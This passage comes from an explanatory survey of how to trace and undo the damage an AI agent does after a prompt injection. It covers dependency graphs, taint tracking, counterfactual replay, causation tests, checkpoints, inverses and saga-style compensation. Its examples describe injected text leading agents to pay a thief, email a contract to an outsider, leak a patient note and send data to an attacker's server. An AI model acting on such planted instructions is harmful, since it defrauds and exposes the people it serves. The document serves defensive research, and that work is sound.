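
The third stage is lenient because it keeps a step if a single piece of untainted evidence supports any part of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget, which the stage keeps even if a sound source supports only the destination. The same rule would probably keep the payment to S, because the payment cited S's genuine invoice as well as the false account number. A company that used this method for payments would need a stricter test that required untainted evidence for each argument of the tool call.

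The main test used GPT-4o, now an old model, on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases with planted faults. After repair with the graph method, the agent gave the right answer in 85.3 per cent of cases. The best alternative, in which a language model read the record and planned the repair, reached 77.3 per cent, and wiping the whole memory reached 40.7 per cent. The graph method also kept every sound memory and needed 5.7 model calls per case, compared with 9.8 for the language model's plans.

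However, many of these repairs did not last. When Wang and colleagues put the user's last request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory, 26.6 per cent of the recovered cases failed again, compared with 12.1 per cent for the language model's plans. Multiplying the two results gives a rough share of cases with a lasting repair:

- graph method: 0.853 × (1 − 0.266) = 63 per cent
- language model's plans: 0.773 × (1 − 0.121) = 68 per cent
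- graph method with nearly every step replayed: 0.840 × (1 − 0.071) = 78 per cent

The calculation assumes that reruns nobody could score would have gone like the others. Replaying nearly everything took 24 model calls per case. The selective version takes far fewer but is less thorough. Most of the relapses involved stale memories, which the agent should have deleted or updated earlier.

It is also unclear how much the tracing contributed. Of the 143 memories that the method flagged because they derived from others, it found support for 141 and set none aside. The language model was better than the graph method at identifying which claims needed correcting, scoring 0.946 out of 1 against 0.566. On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, the graph method was the best at identifying these claims, and it recovered 68 per cent of cases against 54 per cent for the next best method. Every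 figure comes from a single run. On this evidence, the method is an efficient way to get a corrected answer, but not yet a reliable way to find everything that a false memory has contaminated.

The repair covers only the agent's memory and its record of its own steps. If a step sent an email or moved money, Wang and colleagues require some other way to reset or compensate for the effect before the agent repeats the step.

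### Removing a false belief

Undoing an agent's actions without correcting its memory can also fail. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that manages a company's servers and wrongly concludes from a network fault that a database has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and notes that it is sending all traffic to another one. An operator restores the database, but the agent still believes the database has crashed and shuts it down again.

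He and Yu store each belief with its justification set *J*, the evidence and earlier beliefs from which the agent derived it. Following these links back as far as they go gives the full ancestry *J*\*. If *p* is the false belief, its descendants are

Desc(*p*) = {*b* : *p* is in *J*\*<sub>*b*</sub>}.

Here the nodes are beliefs, and Desc(*p*) is the set of beliefs downstream of *p*. The semantic rollback operator deactivates *p* and everything in Desc(*p*), and leaves every other belief in place.

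Some descendants will also have had good evidence behind them. He and Yu restore such a belief only after the agent derives it again from its untainted ancestors alone and a checker approves the result. This rule is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues use, and it suits the invoice example better. To justify the payment to S without the false account number, the agent would have to look up the true one.

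They compared the two kinds of recovery in a simulation with five agents and 100 small services. When only the servers were restored, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per incident. When the system also removed the false belief, the average fell to 0.15. These results come from one recorded run, and much of the set-up was not saved, so He and Yu claim only that the approach is feasible. The operator changes beliefs and depends on a separate system to restore the servers.

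### Diagnosing drift after an injection

An investigator may not know which of the agent's steps were bad. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small language model to find them after an agent has drifted from its task, for example because of a prompt injection. Their "graph" is a flowchart for the diagnosis and does not record dependencies. An outside detector supplies a suspected starting point. The model then goes backwards through the agent's steps, judging whether each one served the task, and stops after several in a row that did. For each bad step, it lists any changes to the outside world and checks the tools' documentation to see whether they are reversible.

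The system's response depends on the kind of drift. If the agent only read things and the cause was momentary, the system deletes the bad part of the message history and the agent tries again. If the cause is still there, such as a malicious email that the agent will read again, the system adds a warning. If the agent has changed anything outside itself, the system reports the case to a person.

The researchers tested recovery on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email and payment services. A GPT-4o agent scored 35.3 per cent when undisturbed and zero after a momentary injection. With the small model's help, it recovered to 27.5 per cent. When the malicious text stayed in place, the agent recovered to 35.0 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent when undisturbed. A weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, recovered to only 7.5 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent, often because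 it failed to use the warning.

None of these recovery tests included an agent that had already changed something. The office agent had changed S's account, paid the thief and sent the contract, so this system would hand the whole incident to a person. Its report could still be useful, since it would list the changes and show which ones looked reversible.

### From memory to the outside world

The open-source project *auditable*, built on Zhao's paper *GRADE* (2026), aims to reverse an agent's outside actions. It records a graph with two layers, one for the order in which steps ran and one for what each step relied on. Each arrow in the second layer has a label showing whether the software observed the dependency, the agent's developer declared it, or an algorithm inferred it. The invoice company could use these labels to decide what to undo. It might reverse a file edit based on an inferred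 arrow but require an observed one before trying to take back a payment.

In the project's main example, an agent approves a payment of $2,083.20 because the budget covers it. Six days later, the budget has fallen below that amount. The software repeats the decision with current figures, gets a different result, and reverses the payment. But the agent wasn't manipulated, and the budget covered the payment at the time. A supplier who had delivered the goods would have good reason to object. Repeating a decision with current data can show that something has changed, but the company still has to ask whether the original decision was wrong.

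The reversal also happens in a demonstration ledger inside the program. To reverse real payments, a user would have to connect the software to a service that can carry out refunds or other compensation.

| System | What it repairs | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Retro (Kim and colleagues) | Files and programs on one computer | Other machines, and most decisions about network traffic |
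| Ancora (Peng and colleagues) | A web server's files and databases | Outside services such as payment gateways, which it only reports |
| Dependency-guided rollback repair (Wang and colleagues) | An agent's memory, record of steps and answer | All outside effects |
| Semantic rollback (He and Yu) | An agent's beliefs | Restoring the servers or other outside systems |
| Drift diagnosis (El Hamraoui and colleagues) | An agent's message history | Any case in which the agent changed something |
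| *auditable* | Committed actions, in a demonstration ledger | The connection to a real payment or refund service |

The invoice company would have to combine several of these. A system like Retro could correct the account number and the summary, but the agent might still remember the thief's number and use it for S's next invoice. Cleaning the agent's memory would prevent that, but only the banks can return the 4,000.

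## When does the graph pick the wrong actions?

In the invoice example, it was clear which documents the agent had relied on for each action, but an investigator usually can't tell. A language model processes its whole context before every tool call. From step 2 of the example onwards, that context includes the user's request, both genuine invoices, the forged note and the record of earlier calls. Any of this text may affect the next call, and the log records only that the text was there.

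A cautious tracker therefore draws an arrow from the forged note to everything the agent did afterwards. It marks steps 2 to 8 for reversal, including renaming the reports in step 3 and the correct payment to T in step 5. Reversing all of these steps would be little better than restoring an old backup.

A tracker that follows only copied values draws far fewer arrows. It connects the note to step 2, because the false account number appears in both, and to step 6 if the note contained the outsider's email address. But it misses actions that the note persuaded the agent to take without supplying any of the values used. Suppose the note had also warned that suppliers would double their late fees at midnight, so the agent paid T three weeks early. T's account number and the 1,500 both came from T's genuine invoice, so no copied value connects the note to the payment.

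### Needless reversal and surviving damage

An excess dependency is an arrow between two items when neither influenced the other. It causes actions to be reversed needlessly, such as taking back T's money. A missing dependency is a real influence that the graph omits, so the repair leaves some of the damage in place.

The two errors rarely cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that the note made an action wrong, *r* the cost of reversing a sound action and *d* the cost of leaving a bad one in place. If reversal works, it is the cheaper choice when *pd* > (1 − *p*)*r*, which means when

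*p* > *r* / (*r* + *d*).

Suppose taking back a correct payment to T would cost the company 300 in fees and staff time, and leaving a wrong one would cost 1,500. The company should then reverse the payment if the chance that it was wrong is more than 300/1,800, or about 17 per cent. For the renamed reports, either mistake would do little harm, and quickly checking the folder would be less trouble than either.

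### How influence travels

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several routes from untrusted material to a consequential tool call. In one of these, explicit data flow, the call includes some of the material's content, possibly reworded. In one example, a web page contains a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and put it into a research memo. The agent does so, and a search for copied phrases finds nothing.

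Implicit influence changes the agent's decision without supplying the content of the call. The early payment to T would be a case of this. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that reads a poisoned search result and sends its findings to an outside server instead of running some code. (The server's address appears in both the search result and the call, so a tracker of copied values might catch this particular attack.)

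An input can influence a much later action through stored memory or another agent. If the office agent saved the thief's number to memory and used it for S's next invoice, the forged note would no longer be in the agent's context, so even the cautious tracker would miss the connection if it checked only the current context. It would also miss the connection if the agent passed the number to a purchasing agent with a separate log.

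### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues built a program, NeuroTaint, that looks for all of these routes in the logs after an agent has finished. It records a graph of tool calls and stores a label with anything the agent saves to memory, so that the item's origin is still known when the agent retrieves it in a later session. For each consequential call, it then takes every piece of untrusted material with a path to that call and applies a series of tests:

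1. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the material when the agent first read it.
2. It measures how much wording the material and the call have in common.
3. It compares their meanings, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
4. It repeats the comparison on short passages, in case one planted sentence is hidden in a long document.
5. If none of these finds a match, it replaces the material with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

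The last step, which is meant to catch persuasion, relies on one model's estimate of what another model would have done. The estimating model also produces the confidence score for its own answer.

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labelled this kind of influence, so they built one with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a real influence. NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, of which 187 contained a real influence (precision 0.921), and it missed 13 of the 200 that did (recall 0.935). Its combined F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that labels data by how trustworthy it is and enforces rules about where it can go.

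| Kind of scenario | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Wording copied exactly or nearly so | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Meaning carried through several rewordings | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Decision changed, content not carried over | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| No influence, ordinary cases | 1 of 180 | 94 of 180 |

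The comparison with FIDES probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the routes that NeuroTaint was built to detect, and two of them checked the labels, although before scoring either system. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Without those four frameworks, FIDES's F1 score would be about 0.58. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of influence, the two systems did almost equally well.

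For an office agent, the most worrying result is in the fifth row. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every scenario in which the agent's output was only similar in topic to the untrusted material. Nearly everything the invoice agent reads and writes is about paying suppliers, so this similarity would be common. If 100 of the 200 harmless scenarios had been like this and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 65 per cent. A second check may help. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios and rejected all 16 false alarms but only 8 of the real cases. However, it was judging whether an action was unsafe, so it might also clear a harmless-looking action that the note had influenced.

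Most of these results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Part of the drop came from scenarios where the stronger model ignored the planted text, so there was no influence to find, but the benchmark still counted one. The figures don't show how much of the drop this explains.

### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) gets a more detailed graph by making the agent report its own sources. For each argument of a tool call, the agent must name the user message or earlier tool results that the value came from, and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software adds fields for these answers to every tool call and removes them before the tool runs. For step 4, the graph should show that the 4,000 came from S's invoice and the account number from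 the company's records. This would be useful in a repair because it separates the sound argument from the corrupted one.

The agent may misreport its sources, especially if an attacker has misled it. Agent-Sentry therefore checks that a value supposedly copied from a trusted source appears there. It also searches the untrusted material for each value, which can reveal that an account number the agent attributes to the user appears in an outsider's email. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Sentry still relies on the agent's own report to some extent, though these checks make it rely on that report less.

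The graph records where values came from, but not why the agent chose to act. Sequeira and colleagues claim that an injected action always has at least one argument from untrusted material. That is true of step 2, but it would be false if the note had told the agent to cancel T's payment, because the agent would take the payment's reference number from the company's own ledger. They also exclude attacks that affect only what the agent writes to its user, such as a misleading answer. They concede that their final check, a language model that compares the action with the user's request, can't reliably spot a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

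Agent-Sentry uses its graph to block attacks before they happen. On runs from two public benchmarks, none of which it had been fitted to, the better version blocked 93.2 per cent of attacks and allowed 87.1 per cent of legitimate runs. These figures also depend on a list of approved values and the language model's verdicts, so they are a poor measure of how many of the graph's arrows were correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, lists NeuroTaint, Agent-Sentry and FIDES among the works that have not yet passed peer review. It also reports that none of the benchmarks in its catalogue tests the complete chain of records from an agent's sources to its results.

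### Is dependence the same as causation?

An arrow in these graphs means that one item may have influenced another, but doesn't establish that it caused the other. That is a question of actual causation, which concerns particular events rather than general claims such as "forged notes cause losses". *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) formalises actual causation for programs that evaluate the ethics of a machine's choices.

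The obvious way to test whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Courts often use this "but-for" test. Sarmiento and colleagues show where it fails with an example of two factories that discharge waste into a lake. Either discharge alone would make the water too dirty for a village's treatment plant. If both factories discharge at once, then by this test neither caused the village to lose its water, because the village would have lost it even if only one had discharged waste.

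They prefer the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, devised by the legal scholar Wright. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome. Both factories then count as causes. If one had discharged several hours before the other, only the earlier one would count, because its waste would already have made the water unusable.

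Now suppose that the forged note urged the agent to pay T today, but T's invoice was due today and the user had already asked the agent to pay it. The agent would have paid T without the note, so the note fails the but-for test. The NESS test is harder to apply, but if the note would have been enough to make the agent pay, the note and the user's request may both be causes. The company should let the payment stand whether or not the note was a cause, because it owed T the money.

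The choice of test matters more when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose a forged note and a forged email both gave the thief's account number for S, and either would have convinced the agent. The but-for test counts neither as a cause, because the other would still have convinced the agent, but the NESS test counts both. NeuroTaint's last step also removes one piece of material at a time, so it could miss both forgeries if they had persuaded the agent without leaving any content in the call.

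If the agent had opened the email only after changing the account, the note alone would have caused the change. The company would still have to remove the email before the agent paid S again, or the agent might repeat the mistake. A correct explanation of what caused the damage can therefore leave out something the repair has to address.

Sarmiento and colleagues work in a deterministic setting, where the same conditions always produce the same result. Language models can produce different results under the same conditions, which makes it harder to say what an agent would have done.

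### Running the agent again without the note

Counterfactual replay means removing the suspect text and running the agent again. If the agent changed S's account with the note in its context but doesn't change it without the note, the note probably caused the change.

A single replay is weak evidence because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that models run on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness. The causes include rounding in the calculations and the way the server groups requests.

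Shah therefore runs many replays and reports a confidence interval. Suppose the company replays step 2 once without the note, and the agent does not change the account. Shah's method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 79 per cent for how often the agent would change the account without the note. If the agent changes the account in 2 of 20 such replays, the interval narrows to 3 to 30 per cent.

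Even unlimited replays may not show what caused an action on a particular occasion. Suppose the agent makes a payment in 90 per cent of runs with the note and 60 per cent without it. Out of 100 runs with the note, 90 include the payment. Without the note, the agent would have paid in 60 of those 100 runs and not in the other 40, so between 30 and 40 of the 90 payments depended on the note. The chance that any particular payment depended on it is therefore between 33 and 44 per cent.

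Replaying from an early step also makes the agent redo every later decision, so a harmless early step can seem important only because a later, decisive step turned out differently. To correct for this, Shah replays from each step in turn and selects the latest one from which a replay still changes the outcome by more than chance. In a run where a planted message leads an agent to issue a refund, this should select the decision to refund instead of the call that carried it out. When two steps jointly cause the outcome, Shah averages each one's contribution over different combinations of the other steps. In a test with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Shah tested both methods only on small artificial models with known causes and did not study tools with real side effects.

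Two runs can diverge quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and reran the agent. Over the next three steps, the agent made the same choice as in the original run only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. By then it was often looking at different pages, so a mismatch was a poor measure of the change's effect.

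He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, avoid this by keeping the agent's past actions as they were and replaying only the next call. They also reword the outside material instead of deleting it, since it may contain facts that the task requires. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". If *P*(*c*) is the probability of a call *c* with the original text and *P*<sub>0</sub>(*c*) is its probability when the text can inform the agent but not direct it, the influence they want to measure is

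log *P*(*c*) − log *P*<sub>0</sub>(*c*).

*ActGuard* (2026) calculates how likely the agent was to choose a tool with and without each passage of text. This requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models. AttriGuard therefore replays the call once and blocks it if the replay produces no equivalent call. The result of a single replay can depend on chance, which ActGuard's calculation avoids.

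Replay methods can also raise many false alarms. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences, including their own system, AgentSentry (a different system from Agent-Sentry), on agents that used GPT-4o. AttriGuard interfered with 26 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 2 per cent for AgentSentry, which also uses replay, though this was not an independent comparison. According to He and colleagues, AttriGuard lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by only about 3 per cent. That doesn't rule out frequent false alarms, because an agent can still finish a task after a wrong intervention.

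Keeping the past fixed during replay can also mislead someone making repairs. If an investigator removes the forged note and replays step 4 but leaves step 2 in place, S's record still contains the thief's account number. The agent pays the thief again, so the note seems to have played no part in the payment. AttriGuard would not normally face this situation, because it is designed to block step 2. An investigator who arrives after step 2 needs the dependency graph, which has an arrow from the changed account to the payment. Replay is better suited to testing whether the note influenced step 2.

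### Setting bounds

A graph that can't settle causation can still limit the number of actions in dispute. Let *L* be the set of actions connected to the forged note by copied values, and *U* the set of all actions that could have been influenced by it, directly or through earlier actions, memory or other agents. If *D* is the set that the note really influenced, then

*L* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *U*,

which means that *D* includes everything in *L* and nothing outside *U*. In the invoice example, *L* contains steps 2, 4, 6 and 7, assuming that the note gave the outsider's address and that the summary repeats details of the payment to S. *U* contains steps 2 to 8. The company can start repairing *L*, leave anything outside *U* alone, and examine steps 3, 5 and 8.

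That examination is fairly easy here. The user's request explains the renamed reports, and T's invoice confirms the account number, the amount and the due date. The accountant can look at the note in step 8. The company can therefore make the right repair without deciding whether the forged note influenced T's payment.

Both bounds can be wrong. If the forged note quoted S's real postal address, which also appears on S's invoice, a tracker might connect the note to a letter that the agent addressed using the invoice, which would make *L* too large. *U* would be too small if the agent had passed the false account number to another agent whose messages nobody logged.

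A company can also shrink the disputed set in advance by giving unrelated tasks separate contexts. If the agent had renamed the reports in a session that never included the forged note or anything derived from it, step 3 would have been outside *U*. If an agent instead runs for months with a single shared memory, *U* may grow to include nearly everything it has done since it read the note.

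## How well can an effect be reversed after it has happened?

Once the company has decided which of the agent's actions to repair, it can restore a checkpoint, run an exact inverse of an action, or compensate for the effect. In the forged note case, the company could recover S's old account number from a saved copy of the supplier file or by reversing that single change, but it can only compensate for the 4,000 in the thief's account.

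### Three techniques

To restore a checkpoint, an operator

1. saves a copy of the state before the agent acts,
2. stops the agent and anything else that is writing to the same state,
3. replaces the current state with the copy, and
4. checks that the two match.

IT Brew reports that Rubrik, a security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Rubrik's general manager for AI warned that bank transfers and anything else outside a customer's control are harder to undo.

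An exact inverse changes back only what the agent changed. Before the agent acts, the software running it records the old value or the operation that would cancel the change, and an operator can run the inverse later if necessary. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should leave critical tasks to ordinary scripts, which can write an "undo file" holding the original state or the exact inverse. Some actions have no inverse unless someone prepares for one. Reversing a deletion requires a surviving copy, so *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the software running an agent should copy each email before the agent deletes it.

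The two techniques treat later work differently. Let *s* be the state before the agent's action *a*, and let *w* be the later work. The current state is *w*(*a*(*s*)), and the company wants *w*(*s*), the state it would have had without the agent's mistake. Restoring the checkpoint gives *s*, which loses the later work. Running the inverse gives

*a*<sup>−1</sup>(*w*(*a*(*s*))),

which equals *w*(*s*) if *a* and *w* would have given the same result in either order. Suppose an agent wrongly adds 100 to a stock count of 10, and a clerk then adds 5 for a delivery, making 115. The checkpoint brings back 10, but subtracting 100 gives the correct figure of 15. If the clerk had doubled the count instead, it would stand at 220. Subtracting 100 would then leave 120, although the count would have been 20 without the mistake.

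Compensation usually needs someone else's cooperation. The company has to find a compensating action, take its inputs from the record of the original action, run it, and record whatever it didn't reverse. For the payment to the thief, the company would send the bank a recall request with the payment's reference number. If only 3,700 of the 4,000 came back, it would record a loss of 300.

### When someone else has changed the same thing

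A restoration can pass its check and still destroy work. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent created a database table, another writer added a row to it, and the undo procedure then deleted the whole table. The check in step 4 above would have passed because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the other writer's row was gone.

They compared simple undo procedures with guarded ones, which first check for later changes. "Fixtures" are the small test files, databases and repositories they built for the comparison.

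| Later change | Simple undo | Guarded undo |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to another paragraph of the file | Restoring the whole file erased the edit in 4 of 4 fixtures | A three-way merge kept it and removed the agent's edit in 4 of 4 |
| Edit to the same line of the file | Restoring the whole file erased the edit in 4 of 4 | The merge left the file for a person to resolve in 4 of 4 |
| New row in a table the agent had created | Dropping the table erased the row in 2 of 2 | The guard stopped the undo and kept the row in 2 of 2 |
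| New Git commit on top of the agent's | Undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in 2 of 2 | The guard stopped the undo and kept the colleague's commit in 2 of 2 |

In the Git result in the last row, the procedure undid a colleague's commit instead of the agent's. It moved the project's history back by one commit, but the colleague had committed after the agent. The colleague's file stayed on the disk, so the work was not entirely lost.

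Undoing an action in Git could also go wrong when nobody else had done anything. As described earlier, undoing a commit made in the middle of a merge lost the markers of the pending merge. Another problem involved staging, which is how a user chooses the changes for the next commit. If a user had staged a file and then kept editing it, removing the file from the staging area and adding it again staged the newer version, so the next commit would include edits the user had not chosen.

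Experiments with changed database rows suggest a good way to write an inverse. Waghmare and Sufi saved a row's old value before the agent changed it, and the undo restored that value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked in both fixtures when someone had changed a different row in the meantime. When someone had changed the same row, the undo left the later value in place. The invoice company could use the same rule for S's account number. If an employee had already telephoned S and entered a new, correct account number, the undo would not overwrite it.

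However, a guard can be too strict. One version restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This never erased later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place even when the later edit was in a different paragraph and a merge would have safely removed the mistake.

Recovery can also depend on details that the agent's tool call does not show. An agent that closes a browser tab may discard something the user was typing, so Waghmare and Sufi tested how much of a draft came back in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored an unsaved draft from a rich editor, which allows bold type and other formatting. If the web page had saved every change in the browser's local storage, the draft returned in all three, even when the user opened the page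 afresh.

In Chromium and Firefox, restarting the browser lost unsaved text that reopening the tab would have recovered. The researchers did not test a restart in Safari. They also controlled Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browsers themselves may not explain all of the differences in the results.

All these tests used small, synthetic examples on local machines, which the researchers chose to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo procedures fail. The later changes were all made after the agent's action and before the undo began. No test covered a colleague saving a file between the guard's check and the restoration, and that edit might still be lost.

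### Sagas

Guards and merges need access to the thing that changed. When an agent has dealt with a bank, a hotel and an airline, nobody can restore all three from one checkpoint. Database researchers worked on a related problem in the 1980s.

A transaction is a group of database operations that either all take effect or all have no effect. Long transactions hold on to parts of the database and make shorter ones wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other work could run in between. The database system guarantees that if the saga doesn't finish, it will run compensating transactions to make up for the transactions that did.

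Call the steps *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and their compensations *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If step *j* fails, the full sequence is

*T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

The failed step needs no compensation, because it is itself a transaction and leaves nothing behind. But the results of each earlier step were visible to everyone as soon as that step finished, so someone may have acted on them before the compensations ran.

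The reverse order matters when a later step relies on an earlier one. Suppose an agent is organising a training day. It opens a project account, moves 500 into it from the company's reserve, and pays a hotel deposit of 300. It then fails to find a trainer. In reverse order, the hotel refunds the 300, the agent moves the 500 back to the reserve, and the bank closes the empty account. If the agent undid the first step first, it would ask the bank to close an account that still held 200. If the bank agreed, there would be no project account to receive the hotel's refund.

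Now suppose the hotel keeps 50 as a cancellation fee. After the refund, the account holds 450, so an instruction to move 500 back to the reserve would fail. The compensation has to move 450 instead, and the company has lost 50. The software therefore needs both a list of compensations written in advance and a record of what each step did and what each compensation achieved.

### From databases to agents

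In a conventional saga, a programmer knows the steps beforehand and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the software has to find compensations for whatever the agent did.

*GoEX* was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent. Patil and colleagues wanted people to judge the result of an action instead of approving the action beforehand, because a wrong outcome is often easier to spot than an error in code. This is only reasonable if the person can reverse a bad outcome or limit the damage. The researchers proposed letting users make a task all-or-nothing, so that any failure returns the system to its starting state. To avoid saving a new version after every action, the software would group actions and save a checkpoint for each group.

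The *GoEX* paper also noted that undo depends on access. Someone with full control of a database can usually reverse a change to it, but a user of an email service has fewer options. If an action had no undo, *GoEX* would restrict the agent instead, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. One of the paper's examples of an undo is deleting a message sent in Slack, the workplace chat service, but this has no effect on colleagues who have already read it.

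*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents. In its main example, a language model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the user approves it. The system then books the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home, pairing each booking with a cancellation. It logs every step's inputs and outputs, the agent's reasons, and a graph of which bookings depend on which. If the Cologne hotel is full, a simple saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. SagaLLM is designed to use the graph to identify the necessary cancellations, then replan only the affected part of the trip.

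However, the tests used scheduling puzzles instead of bookings. In one, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m. when an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times near the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat, one of the drivers, left for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM guards against this error by keeping a permanent log of completed actions, which replanning cannot alter. This is sensible, since an agent can't reverse an action it has lost track of. But Chang and Geng mostly work through individual cases and do not report success rates. The puzzles are also weak evidence about cancelling real bookings, because "compensation" in them means revising a timetable.

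### Robust Agent Compensation

SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the plan's code and find the compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves more of the recovery into ordinary software that can be attached to an existing agent.

1. It records every tool call in a permanent log, with its inputs and result.
2. If a call fails and the cause seems temporary, it waits and tries again.
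3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
4. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse and runs a compensation for each completed call.
5. It adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

For the fourth step, RAC needs pairs of tools, such as one that books a flight and one that cancels it. It also needs the location of the second tool's inputs, such as the booking's confirmation number. The agent's developer can supply this information, or the tool's maker can include it in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to infer it. This happened in most of the tests, so even this design usually depended on a model's judgement about how to undo actions.

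The most relevant tests introduced failures that the agent's instructions had not mentioned. The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM, with an ordinary agent, and with the same agent given instructions and examples for recovering from errors. They ran each problem three times.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
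| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The third problem tests compensation most directly, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings. RAC succeeded, but the results list 15 compensations, while three clean runs would need only six. It had probably booked and cancelled some of the same flights more than once. Real airlines might have charged a fee for each extra cancellation.

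SagaLLM had the same trouble, but worse. When Perera and colleagues ran it once more on the second problem, without their usual limits on planning and text, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping without a solution.

RAC and SagaLLM both did well in simulated customer service, where the benchmark counts a task as a success if the agent completes it, or if the agent leaves everything clean and hands the customer to a person. On telecom problems, SagaLLM scored 100 per cent and RAC 99 per cent, but SagaLLM fully completed only 2 per cent of the tasks, compared with RAC's 99 per cent. A company that mainly wants to avoid damage might be content with either, but it would need many more staff with SagaLLM.

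The comparison has several weaknesses. The published SagaLLM code did not run properly and its authors did not reply, so Perera and colleagues tested a version they had repaired themselves. They ran each problem only three times. For one of the scheduling problems, they report three successes out of three for RAC in one place and one out of three in another, apparently with the same model. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fairly old model. When they tried the more capable GPT-5.4 on the three flight bookings, every method, including RAC, failed all three times. The researchers blame hallucination, but they studied too few runs to be sure.

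### When a compensation fails

A compensation can fail, for example because a hotel refuses a refund or a cancellation service is down. RAC stops at the first failure and sends the user an error. In the training-day example, if the hotel refused to return its deposit, RAC would not move the remaining 200 back to the reserve. Stopping is safer than running the next compensation with the wrong amount, but here it leaves undisputed money idle. With a dependency graph, the software could continue with any compensation that doesn't rely on the failed one. Either way, the person who takes over needs to know which compensations worked, which failed, and which the software never tried.

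RAC handles a missing compensation differently. If it can't find a tool that reverses an action, it proceeds as if the action had no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error for every action without a compensation would disrupt ordinary work, since a harmless print command has no "unprint" either. They leave better solutions, such as asking the user, to future work. Assuming no side effects is dangerous for the invoice company, because no tool can unsend the contract that the agent emailed to the outsider. RAC would treat that email like the print command, so the rollback would skip the most harmful action without reporting it.

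The current version of RAC also reverses everything in the log. After the forged note, it would try to take back T's correct payment and restore the reports' old names. The rollback might also never start, because every call the agent made had succeeded. RAC can look for errors that a user describes in a prompt, but someone would have to think to describe this one. It is better suited to a task that fails partway than to one that an attacker has manipulated but that finishes without errors.

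### Restoring the agent but not the world

Sometimes the agent itself fails, and the framework automatically returns it to a checkpoint. The agent may then repeat something it has already done, as in the experiment with 96 workflows described earlier.

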